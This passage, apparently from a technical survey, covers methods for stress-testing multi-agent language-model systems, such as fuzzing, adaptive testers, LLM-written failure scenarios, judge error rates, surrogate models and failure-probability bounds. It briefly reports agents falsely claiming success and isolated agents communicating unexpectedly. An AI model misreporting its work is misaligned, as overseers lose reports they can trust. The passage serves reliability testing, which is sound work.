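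FLARE's language model reads the source code and writes a specification of what each agent should do, which tools it may call, when it speaks and how a run should end. It then lists the legal paths, which are the orders in which the agents may speak. If ShortsMaker's agents choose their own order, the voice actor and the designer can swap places, which gives two legal paths. *Inter-agent coverage* is the share of legal paths that at least one test has followed, so tests that follow only one of the two score 50%. *Intra-agent coverage* is the share of listed behaviours that the agents have shown. The list includes bad behaviours, such as producing nothing for three turns.

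The rest is *fuzzing*, running a program on many altered inputs and watching for errors. A language model writes the initial tasks. FLARE then randomly changes one agent's model, the randomness of its replies, or the initial order of the agents. If a test reaches a new path or behaviour, FLARE becomes more likely to reuse that test's task and the kind of change that led there. It never rewrites a task during fuzzing, because the specification might no longer fit the new one.

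Hui and colleagues tested 16 open-source applications with 80 to 550 lines of code each. Inter-agent coverage was 96.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best of three existing tools. FLARE also found five crashes and 56 previously unknown failures that didn't crash the program:

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does its task wrongly | 25 | It analyses property in Milan when its instructions specify Rome |
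| An agent misuses or omits a tool | 16 | Its program needs a software package that doesn't exist |
| The run ends too early or not at all | 11 | The limit on rounds is too low for the task |
| An agent speaks out of turn | 4 | It acts before the agent whose output it needs |

The other tools found only crashes, between two and six each, and they had no way to recognise anything else. The comparison therefore reflects FLARE's judge more than its search. When Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-4.1 inside FLARE, the count rose from 56 to 67 although inter-agent coverage fell to 90.6%, which supports this conclusion.

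Coverage of legal paths is hard to use as a measure for the market. If 100 agents each spoke once in any order, there would be about $10^{158}$ paths, and no feasible number of tests would raise coverage noticeably above zero. Testers would need coarser categories, such as which groups of agents panicked first.

### A tester that interviews the developer

The tester in *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) scans the code of the agent under test, asks the developer questions one at a time, and searches the web for papers and bug reports about similar systems. It uses this information to draft a list of likely weaknesses, which the developer can correct. For each weakness, it invents a user with a personality and a goal, holds a conversation with the agent, and scores the result from 1 to 10.

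The score determines how hard the next test is. If test $i$ had difficulty $d_i$ and score $s_i$, the tester calculates

$$q_i = d_i + 3\left(2\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i - 5.5}{2}\right) - 1\right), \qquad d_{k+1} = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-|s_i - 5.5|/3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $q_i$ stays between 1 and 10. The first test has a difficulty of 5.5. If the agent scores 8, the next test has a difficulty of 7.2, and if it then scores 3, the one after that has 6.3. The tests therefore settle near the point where the agent starts to fail.

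Komoravolu and Mrini compared the tool with ten professional annotators on a travel planner and a program that writes Wikipedia-style articles. The tool took 20 to 30 minutes, and the annotators took ten days, including scheduling. The tool and the annotators both found that the travel planner handled constraints poorly. Five annotators also complained about the planner's tone and three about the article-writing program's, but the tool missed these problems.

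The paper concludes that the tool finds more diverse failures than the annotators. The travel results only partly support this. Five categories appear only on the tool's list, but the travel planner scored between 8.2 and 8.9 out of 10 on four of them, so the tool had mostly found things the planner does well. The article writer's results are better evidence, because it scored only 3.5 on contradictory requests, a category no annotator had raised.

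Reading the code and searching the web seem to help. Without them, the variance of the scores for weaknesses that humans had also reported rose from 3.23 to 7.15, and the article writer's use of sources dropped from 6.0 to 1.7. Komoravolu and Mrini warn that their method may miss rare but catastrophic failures, and that testing several agents together would require changes to the tests and the judge.

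### Tree search over topics

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that a language model gets wrong. Each node in its search tree is a question with a checked answer. The generator, a language model that can run Python and search the web, writes new questions. In *macro* steps, it sees representative questions from the search so far and writes one on a different topic. In *micro* steps, it varies one question slightly, for instance by replacing a name. The search decides where to go next with nearly the same formula as the tree search in adaptive stress testing, but replaces the average reward with the share of a node's follow-up questions that the tested model failed.

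Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions for each of five benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. They grouped the failures by what the question was about and how the answer was wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search produced 11 groups of failures, compared with two from the existing benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, it produced 19, compared with four. Depending on the model, between 32% and 50% of the failures did not fit any group.

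### Scenarios for whole populations

These tools test one model or a small team. No published system seems to run the whole loop on a large population of agents and search for systemic failures, but several studies implement parts of it.

*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) comes closest to using language models to write stress scenarios. Language models play the participants in a digital currency market, and those playing attackers came up with timing attacks and coordinated rumours. One round with the language models takes 45 to 90 seconds, so the paper uses them to discover scenarios and runs the large experiments with simple programs that imitate their behaviour at a thousandth of the cost.

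*WhatIf* (2026) simulates more than 12,000 agents, but people write the interventions, such as a blocked exit or a revised announcement. The simulator calls a language model only when an agent's situation changes, which keeps the simulation affordable. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents arrange meetings for professors and students. The researchers chose the scenarios, and a language model annotated the logs. *When Stress Becomes Signal* gives a team of models stressed versions of a prompt, such as a supervisory review of an invented Spanish bank.

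*X-AgentRed* (2026) has a language model write and revise stress scenarios in a simulated world of 30 online services with 914 tools. Only one personal agent acts in that world, so the simulation can't show failures that spread between agents.

### Familiar disasters

A language model asked for ways a market could fail will probably suggest a bank run, a rumour and a hacked supplier, then repeat them in different words. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) warns that relying on these models can narrow the range of ideas to established norms. This is a serious problem for a search meant to find unexpected failures.

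One remedy is to show the generator what it has already tried, as ProbeLLM does, and the larger number of failure groups suggests that this helps. But what counts as a different topic still depends on the generator. In the market, testers could require each new scenario to use a combination of disturbances that no earlier scenario has used. They could also use part of the testing budget for random combinations, with no story linking the disturbances. Most of these would be harmless, but they wouldn't depend on what the generator can come up with.

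Familiar scenarios aren't worthless either. If a plain rumour triples prices, the developers should know about it before they look for anything more exotic.

### Scenarios the simulator can't run

A language model may write a scenario that the simulator can't represent, such as a warehouse fire that destroys half a supplier's stock when the simulator has no warehouses. To avoid this, testers can limit the model to a fixed set of operations. *ABSClaw* (2026) has a language model build social simulations by combining 26 operations instead of writing its own code, and evaluates this on 193 tasks in ten fields. The market's ten kinds of disturbance could serve as such a set.

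Limiting the model to a fixed set of simulator operations makes every scenario executable, but the model can still translate a scenario wrongly. For example, if the simulator can't reduce a supplier's stock, the model might turn a fire at the supplier into a false message about a fire. Agents that believed the message would then look gullible, although they would have been right in the original story. Testers should have the model report any part of a scenario it can't express, which would also show them what the simulator lacks.

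Plausibility needs a separate check. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) generated economic crises for seven large economies and filtered them with a two-layer audit. Of 840 scenarios from each model, 838 from GPT-5.6-luna passed, as did 744 from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Impossible scenarios may therefore be a minor problem with a strong model, at least when a scenario consists of a few economic figures. A sequence of messages among 100 agents can be implausible in many more ways. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses a second language model to check the quality of generated workplace scenarios, and the market's testers could do the same before running theirs.

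### When the judge is wrong

An error by the judge can create a false failure or hide a real one. Five annotators who checked samples of ProbeLLM's output agreed with the judge every time, but found only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of ProbeLLM's questions. If 6.4% of all the questions had wrong reference answers, and each of those counted as a failure, 22% of GPT-5.2's failures would be false. For a weak model that fails 81% of the time, the same calculation gives 8%. As with invalid tests, the share of false failures grows as real ones become rarer.

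Hui and colleagues checked FLARE's specifications by hand and found 61 of 64 parts correct. They give no false-alarm rate for the 56 failures they report, so some of the additional 11 that Gemini found may be false alarms.

High overall agreement can hide a high rate of false failures. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 50 answers and found that they agreed on 48. Humans had accepted only seven of the 50, and the judge rejected one of those seven. A false-alarm rate of one in seven would ruin a search for rare failures, but with so few accepted answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 58%.

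*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies failures that judges miss in customer transactions, and argues that testers should use the measured miss rate to correct the quality they report. If a judge flags a share $r$ of all runs, a share $a$ of the good runs and a share $b$ of the failed ones, the true failure rate is

$$\pi = \frac{r - a}{b - a}.$$

Suppose the market fails in one run out of 1,000, and the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The judge then flags 1.079% of all runs, and the formula correctly estimates the failure rate as 0.1%. But if testers thought the false-alarm rate $a$ was 0.9%, they would estimate a failure rate of 0.23%. For rare failures, the correction works only if testers know the false-alarm rate very precisely.

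Requiring two judge models to agree that a run failed, as X-AgentRed does, reduces false alarms. If each judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs, and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags one good run in 10,000 but catches only 64% of failures. The reduction in false alarms would be smaller if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

A better solution is to check the outcome with a program where possible, instead of using a judge. Agents often report success when they have failed, and a judge that reads only the conversation may count these failures as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims against the state of the database. Among agents that explicitly say when they have finished, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures on a set of everyday app tasks. The market's testers can likewise calculate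 from the orders whether prices tripled, and use the language model only for questions that no formula can answer, such as whether two agents colluded.

### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes the scenarios and plays the agents, it may not generate the situations it handles badly. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this. With GPT-5.2 as the target, and apparently also as the generator, the search found five groups of failures. With the same target, it found ten when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions. The error rate was about the same with Claude as with GPT-5.2 (32% and 29%), so a larger number of failures doesn't explain the difference. Changing the generator mattered much less when DeepSeek V3.2 was the target. The search then found ten groups with GPT-5.2, nine with Claude and twelve with Llama.

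Agents in a market may also share blind spots. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced trading programs in a simulated market with language models and found that the models' errors were correlated, more strongly for more capable models. Replacing more of the programs still brought prices closer to the true value, but not when all the models relied on the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could be less stable than one with only random traders.

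Testers can use generators from several developers, which adds little to the total expense because most of it comes from the simulation. They should probably include the agents' own model, since it may be the most effective at persuading a copy of itself. Human testers remain useful for finding failures that all the models miss, as the complaints about tone show.

### From scenarios to a probability

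If a language model writes 250 scenarios and 75 of them make the market fail, the 30% failure rate reflects the model's skill at writing scenarios as much as it reflects the market. When Huang and colleagues compared three search methods on the same model, starting from the same benchmark, the failure rates were 35%, 45% and 75%. Such a rate is a failure probability only if the scenarios appear as often as they would in real operation, but the generator is designed to favor scenarios that cause failures.

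These scenarios can still serve as starting points for the earlier methods. An evolutionary search can use them as its first parents. If a failing scenario contains 120 disturbances, delta debugging can reduce it to the few needed to cause the failure. Testers then know which probabilities to raise for importance sampling.

They can also combine several scenarios in one proposal distribution:

$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \lambda\, p(\mathbf{x}) + (1-\lambda)\sum_k a_k\, q_k(\mathbf{x}).$$

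Here $q_k$ is the disturbance model adjusted to make the disturbances in scenario $k$ common, the shares $a_k$ add up to 1, and a share $\lambda$ of the runs comes from the original model $p$. The language model chooses which disturbances to make common, and an ordinary program draws the runs. If the language model wrote every run itself, testers could not reliably calculate $q$ or the weights that depend on it.

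Suppose the generator proposes two scenarios for the market with seven possible trajectories, one with a false message about a shortage and one with a misread price. Testers take 10% of runs from the original model and 45% from each scenario. Each of the three false messages appears in 20% of runs under the first scenario, and agent 12 misreads the price in half of the runs under the second. In 1,000 runs, about 270 fail through a false message, with a weight of 0.0022 each, and about 225 fail through the misread price, with a weight of 0.0018 each. The raw failure rate is 49.5%, but the weighted estimate of the failure probability is 0.001, which is correct.

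A useless scenario wastes runs without biasing the estimate. If testers added one that never led to failure and gave each of the three scenarios a 30% share, only a third of the runs would fail instead of half. Leaving aside the one-in-a-million hostile instruction, the standard error would rise by about 40%. A missing scenario is more dangerous because it usually makes the estimate too low, a problem Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also mixes runs from the original model into its proposal, but those runs would usually miss the same failure.

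The judge's errors also carry over into the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) defines the quantity to estimate using a judge of harm, so importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would report harm. If the judge wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, a market that never fails would appear to fail once in 1,000 runs, however many runs the testers add.

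## Surrogate models when each simulation is expensive

The estimate that combined two scenarios took 1,000 full runs of the market, whose cost depends on the price of language models. The figure of $5 per run was based on a tenth of a cent per call. But an agent that reads the price feed, its messages and its own notes could easily use 2,000 tokens per step. A run with 100 agents and 50 steps would then use 10 million tokens, which cost $20 at $2 per million.

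Providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. If each call reads 1,800 tokens and writes 200, the prices of November 2026 give these costs:

| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One run | 500 runs | 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.40 | $700 | $14 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $28 | $14,000 | $280 million |
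| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $112 | $56,000 | $1.1 billion |

The price for Luna comes from Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) and the other two from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Providers also charge less for input they have already stored. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* lists stored input for Sol at $0.10 per million tokens, so if two thirds of the input is stored, a run costs $16.60 instead of $28. These prices change quickly. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of an older Luna model by 80% in July 2026, which would have lowered the cost of a run from $15 to $3. Still, most testers can afford 500 runs on a cheap or mid-priced model, but hardly any can afford 10 million.

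Updating a simulated agent that follows short rules, such as a bird that steers by its nearest neighbours, takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a language model needs for a reply. *TeraAgent* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) simulated 501.51 billion such agents on 84,096 processor cores, or about six million agents per core.

Testers who can run only a few hundred simulations can fit a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and use it to choose which simulations to run.

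### Predictions with an uncertainty

A common surrogate is the *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result at every untried setting and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It assumes that similar settings give similar results. One way to express this is

$$k(x, x') = s^2\, e^{-|x - x'|/\ell},$$

where $k$ is the covariance between the results at settings $x$ and $x'$, $s$ is the typical spread of the results and $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Given the results $\mathbf{y}$ of the runs so far and an average $m$ assumed beforehand, the prediction and its variance at an untried setting $x$ are

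$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

$K$ holds the covariances between all pairs of past runs, and $\mathbf{k}$ those between $x$ and each past run.

Suppose the market's shared price feed lags by up to 40 steps, in multiples of five, and testers want to know how high prices go. They fix the random seeds, so each delay always gives the same peak price. Three runs, with delays of 0, 20 and 40 steps, give peaks of 12, 36 and 24. A peak of 30 or more is a failure. With $m = 20$, $s = 10$ and $\ell = 20$, the Gaussian process predicts the rest:

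| Delay | Predicted peak price | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 (simulated) | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 17.8 | 5.9 | 2% |
| 10 | 23.5 | 6.8 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.5 | 5.9 | 46% |
| 20 | 36 (simulated) | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 64% |
| 30 | 28.9 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 35 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 26% |
| 40 | 24 (simulated) | 0 | 0% |

At a delay of 10, for example, the runs at 0 and 20 each get a weight of 0.44, so the prediction is $20 + 0.44 \cdot (12 - 20) + 0.44 \cdot (36 - 20) = 23.5$. The uncertainty is largest halfway between two runs.

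### Which run to pay for next

*Bayesian optimization* repeatedly fits the surrogate, uses it to choose the next setting, and runs the simulator there. To find the worst outcome, testers can choose the setting with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of two, the highest bound is 44, at a delay of 25. Suppose the simulator returns a peak of 41 there. After refitting, the highest bound is 46, at a delay of 30, where the run gives 38. The next choice is a delay of 15, with a bound just above 41, and the run gives 22. No untried delay now has a bound above 41, the highest peak found, so the search stops after six of the nine possible runs. The number of runs saved is small with nine settings but grows quickly with more inputs.

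Testers who instead want to know how long a delay the market can tolerate should look for the boundary between safety and failure. Starting again from the table, they would choose a delay of 15 because its 46% chance of failure is closest to 50%.

Testers also have to consider how common each delay is when they estimate the failure probability. Suppose the feed has no delay in 90% of runs, a delay of 5 in 9%, a delay of 10 in 0.9%, and so on. A delay of 5 has only a 2% chance of causing a failure, but it is common enough to account for nearly half of the estimated failure probability (0.0018 out of 0.0039). A run at that delay would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the estimate more than a run at 15 or 25.

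### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use all three kinds of rule together. Their method needs to know only whether each run failed. It passes a Gaussian process through an S-shaped curve, which turns its output into a failure probability between 0 and 1. In each round, it refits the surrogate and chooses three runs:

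1. *Explore.* Run the simulator where the surrogate's uncertainty is largest.
2. *Refine the boundary.* Run it where the predicted failure probability is close to one half.
3. *Sample failures.* Draw a setting from the disturbance model, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure after an allowance for uncertainty.

The first two rules also favour likely settings at first, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole space. Finally, the method evaluates the surrogate at about 250,000 settings on a grid and adds up the probabilities of the settings where the surrogate predicts failure.

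Moss and colleagues tested the rules separately on a problem with two inputs and two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. They gave each version 90 runs and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

| Rules used | Error in the failure probability | Share of all settings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 4.4% | 98.0% |
| Refine the boundary only | 94% | 96.0% |
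| Sample failures only | 22% | 96.0% |
| All three | 3.6% | 97.8% |

Without exploration, the boundary rule tends to concentrate on the first failure region it finds. On three test problems with known answers and 999 runs each, the full method had errors between 0.1% and 0.7%. On two of the problems, spreading the same number of runs evenly or at random gave errors of 17% to 58%. On the third, an evenly spaced grid did nearly as well, with an error of 0.3%.

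They then applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images, while plain sampling would have produced about six misses. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 images. The true value for this network is unknown, and plain sampling would need about 17,000 images to check the estimate to within 10%.

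### Surrogates for simulated economies

Economists who simulate markets of rule-following traders face a similar problem when they look for settings that make a simulation behave like a real market. Lamperti, Roventini and Sani (2017), in *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates*, trained surrogates on two such models. In one, two types of trader buy and sell an asset, and the goal was to find settings that produce daily returns like those of the S&P 500 share index. Fewer than 1% of settings qualified, so the task resembles a search for rare failures.

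Their surrogate combines many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. They began with a small set of simulated settings, and in each round they chose new ones from those that the surrogate predicted would match. They tried budgets from 250 to 2,500 runs, trained the surrogate 100 times with each budget, and tested it on at least 10,000 settings it had not seen.

With 2,500 runs, the surrogate found about 75% of the matching settings when it learned only whether each run matched. It found nearly 95% when it also learned how good the match was, and about 70% with only 500 runs. A graded score therefore helps a surrogate as much as it helps the searches described earlier. In the other model, which simulates firms looking for new technologies, the surrogate found 80% with yes-or-no results and 90% with graded ones. The surrogates were 500 and 3,750 times faster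 than the simulations. Lamperti and colleagues still advise using the original model to check the settings a surrogate finds. Later work, such as *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026), pairs surrogates with evolutionary search.

### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

Testers sometimes already have a cheap approximation, such as a driving simulator with simplified sensors. *Multi-fidelity search* looks for failures there first and then adapts them to the expensive simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this with the *backward algorithm*:

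1. Use adaptive stress testing to find a failure in the cheap simulator.
2. Replay its disturbances in the expensive simulator, where the run may no longer fail.
3. Start ten steps before the end of that run, and train a policy to cause a failure from there.
4. Once it succeeds, move the starting point back four steps and continue training, until the policy can cause a failure from the beginning.

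If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm discards the run as a product of the faster simulator's inaccuracy. These attempts take little computation because most of them start near the end of the run.

Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table shows how many simulation steps it took to find a failure.

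| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Expensive steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times fewer, longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| A simple noise model in place of a simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

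The saving depends on how long a step takes in each simulator. In the third case, searching in the fast simulator first saves time only if a fast step takes less than about a quarter as long as a slow one. Starting from the policy trained in the fast simulator reduced the slow steps to 2,750 in that case, but Koren and colleagues saw other cases where this shortcut found no failure and training from scratch did. They also ran the method on NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial simulator, where it found a failure in 4,060 steps and ten hours.

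They warn against using the method to estimate failure probabilities, since some failures in the expensive simulator may have no counterpart in the cheap one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both cheap and expensive simulators. Some of their reported figures are inconsistent, but on any reading the cheap simulators missed about three quarters or more of the failures in the expensive ones.

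SimFusion therefore trains a model to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a scenario, and uses the fast simulator only if agreement is likely. In the same search time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the slow simulator alone, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate that predicted the score directly. In one of the three driving scenarios, the search with that surrogate found fewer failures than the slow simulator alone, 88 per run compared with 129. SimFusion also missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the slow one, depending on the driving system.

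### Cheaper agents

In the market, a small language model could stand in for a large one. At the prices above, a run with GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much as one with GPT-6.2 Sol. Testers could run 1,000 markets on Luna for $1,400 and, if 40 failed, replay the disturbances from those 40 on Sol for $1,120.

Rules fitted to the agents' replies would need even less computation, and could simulate millions of markets with almost none. Testers could base the rules on the curves from the threshold experiment described earlier, which show how often an agent orders early once its contacts have done so. The rules would leave out everything the curves don't measure, such as the wording of a rumour.

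There seems to be little evidence on how well either substitute preserves systemic failures. The bank-run experiments give reason for doubt, because coalitions saved the bank with some models and hardly ever with others. A substitute that imitates single replies well may still trigger a run at a different point.

Even a good substitute helps with only part of the failure probability:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(C)\,P(F \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(F \mid \text{not } C),$$

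where $C$ means that the cheap market fails and $F$ that the full one does. Suppose the cheap market fails in one run out of 1,000 and half of these failures also occur in the full market. They contribute 0.0005. If the full market also fails in one out of every 1,000 runs that the cheap market passes, those failures contribute twice as much. Testers can find them only by paying for full runs that the cheap market marked as safe.

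### Where surrogates go wrong

Sudden collapse is hard for a Gaussian process to predict because the model assumes that nearby settings give similar results. If the market stays calm when seven agents panic and collapses when eight do, runs with two, four and six panicking agents all look calm and don't suggest a jump. The model's uncertainty doesn't reveal the jump either, because its formula contains the settings of past runs but not their results. An unusual result therefore doesn't raise the uncertainty unless testers also re-estimate $s$ and $\ell$. Decision trees can represent a jump, but only after at least one run has ended in collapse.

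Large numbers of inputs are also a problem. According to Lamperti and colleagues, Gaussian processes become inefficient beyond about a dozen inputs and impractical beyond 20, while the market has 5,000 combinations of agent and step. The grid that Moss and colleagues used for two inputs would need $3 \cdot 10^{13}$ points for five. Testers can instead describe each run by a few summary numbers, such as how many agents receive a false message, when it arrives and how long the feed lags. This treats agents as interchangeable, as in the reduction by symmetry, so two runs with the same summary can end differently because different agents received the message.

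The surrogate has to treat such differences as noise, along with the randomness of the agents' replies. Testers can add a noise variance to the diagonal of $K$ so that the surrogate doesn't treat each result as exact. If a single run gives a peak of 41 and the noise has a standard deviation of 6, the prediction at that setting becomes 35.4, give or take 5.1, ignoring other runs. Averaging repeated runs is more expensive. In one test, Lamperti and colleagues ran each of 500 settings 100 times. The same number of market runs would cost $1 million at $20 each. Moss and colleagues also tested their method on a small navigation problem in which the same start can lead to success or failure. With their method, about 9% of runs ended in failure, compared with 0.041% under plain sampling.

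A surrogate's most serious weakness is that it can be accurate overall and still misjudge rare failures. In the test of Moss and colleagues' three rules, every version classified at least 96% of the settings correctly, but the error in the failure probability ranged from 3.6% to 94%. False alarms are as much of a problem here as with an unreliable judge. If the market fails in one run out of 100,000 and the surrogate wrongly predicts failure in one out of 1,000, a million predictions contain about ten real failures and 1,000 false alarms. Checking every predicted failure in the full simulator would cost about $20,000. This would remove the false alarms but miss any failure that the surrogate marked as safe.

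It seems better to use the surrogate to choose runs and take the results from the full simulator. With a budget of $10,000, testers could use 300 runs to fit the surrogate, then use it as a proposal distribution for the other 200. If half of those 200 runs failed, with the failures in roughly their true proportions, importance sampling would estimate the failure probability to within about 7%. Errors in the surrogate would then mostly waste runs, although any kind of failure it missed would usually make the estimate too low, as with any proposal distribution.

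## What it shows when a search finds no failure

Suppose the testers of the market spend their whole budget and prices never triple. They might then argue as follows:

1. The failure event covers every way the market could fail badly.
2. The search can introduce whatever would cause such a failure.
3. The simulated market behaves like the real one.
4. If the simulated market could fail, the search would have found a failure.
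5. The search found none, so the real market is safe.

According to Corso and colleagues, engineers usually consider a system safe if they find no failure after adequately exploring the possible disturbances, or if the estimated failure probability is low enough.

More searching supports only the fourth step and can't fix a badly chosen failure event, a missing disturbance or an unrealistic simulator. All three mistakes happen in practice. OpenAI's testers did not expect isolated agents to communicate, a simulator that draws every fault independently almost never produces a shared outage, and low-fidelity driving simulators missed about three quarters of the failures in high-fidelity ones. If the testers give each of the first three steps an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%.

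### What an empty search is worth

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that a failure exists, and let $d$ be the search's *detection power*, the chance that it finds a failure that exists. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failure exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, the probability that a failure exists after the search finds none is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Someone who was 90% sure of a failure beforehand should still be 78% sure. If the first three premises have only a 73% chance of all being true, the effective power falls to 44%, and the probability of a failure rises from 29% to 36%. Even if the search never missed a failure in the simulator, the probability would then be 21%.

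A second search with the same power that also found nothing would lower the 29% to 14%, but only if it misses failures independently of the first. The same algorithm with new random seeds will probably miss many of the same failures, so a different kind of search would be more informative.

### Planting failures to measure power

Testers can measure detection power by planting failures. A colleague secretly changes the market so that it fails under certain conditions, for example by instructing an agent to buy a supplier's whole stock if a stale price follows a false message. The testers then run their usual search and count how many planted failures it finds.

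An average over all the planted failures can mislead. Suppose a search finds 30 out of 50:

| Disturbances needed | Planted | Found | Chance that such a failure remains, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20 | Near 0% |
| Two | 20 | 9 | 35% |
| Three | 10 | 1 | 47% |

The overall power is 60%, but an empty search gives almost no evidence that there are no failures needing three disturbances. People also tend to plant failures they can easily imagine, so the measured power is probably too high for failures that nobody has thought of.

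*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for kinds of task on which one way of organising an agent loses its advantage over another. Xu, Sun and colleagues checked the method by planting such a weakness. With 200 independent groups of results, the method picked out the right kind of task in 92.1% of trials and confirmed the weakness in 70.1% of those, or 64.6% of all trials.

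The method retests each finding on separate tasks, because the best or worst result of a search is partly luck. Xu and colleagues split 80 tool-use tasks into two halves and ran three agent designs twice on each task. With the model Qwen3-8B, a design that added planning and checking beat the basic one by 3.75 percentage points on the first half, or three of 80 runs. On the second half, the advantage was zero.

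Finding no difference between the two designs doesn't show that they are equally good. Xu and colleagues write that their studies "do not establish equivalence or safety", since 40 tasks give little power to detect a difference of practical size. Testers who repair the market need fresh disturbances to check the repair, and enough of them that a remaining failure would probably show up.

### The rule of three

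Random runs allow a more precise statement. If testers draw $n$ independent runs from the disturbance model and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*: after $n$ runs without a failure, the failure probability is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The confidence describes the procedure. If the true probability were higher than $3/n$, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a failure.

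Testers need 300,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure probability is below $10^{-5}$. At the prices given earlier, those runs cost $420,000 with GPT-6 Luna and $8.4 million with GPT-6.2 Sol. Corso and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it requires about 18 billion runs to support the same claim because it doesn't account for how little outcomes vary from run to run when failures are rare.

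*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to conversations with language-model agents. If 150 conversations in a row lead to no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should lead to one. According to the paper, testers have to fix the number of conversations in advance and restart the count if the mix of tasks changes.

The rule of three doesn't apply to runs chosen by an adaptive search. In the market with seven possible trajectories, the failure probability is 0.001. A search could get stuck on failed orders and try 10,000 variations of them without tripling the price. The rule would then put the failure probability below 0.0003, less than a third of the true value. An adaptive search may try far harsher conditions than occur in real operation. Finding no failure is then stronger evidence, but the number of runs alone doesn't turn it into a probability. Testers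 should set aside some randomly drawn runs and apply the rule only to those.

Forcing a provider outage, as suggested for multilevel splitting, also saves runs here. If outages happen in one run out of 1,000 and the market survives 300 forced ones, then with 95% confidence it fails in at most 1% of outages, so failures that involve an outage have a probability of at most $10^{-5}$ per run. Without forcing outages, the same bound would take 300,000 runs. The bound doesn't cover failures that happen without an outage.

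### Repeated runs and an uncertain mix of inputs

Runs also have to be independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, so the rule of three would put its failure probability below 3.3%. The paper's method gives a range of 0.05% to 3.6%, which reflects how much the average estimate depends on prior assumptions but doesn't include sampling error. But repeated readings of the same page are not independent tests, and when Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the top of the range rose to 34%.

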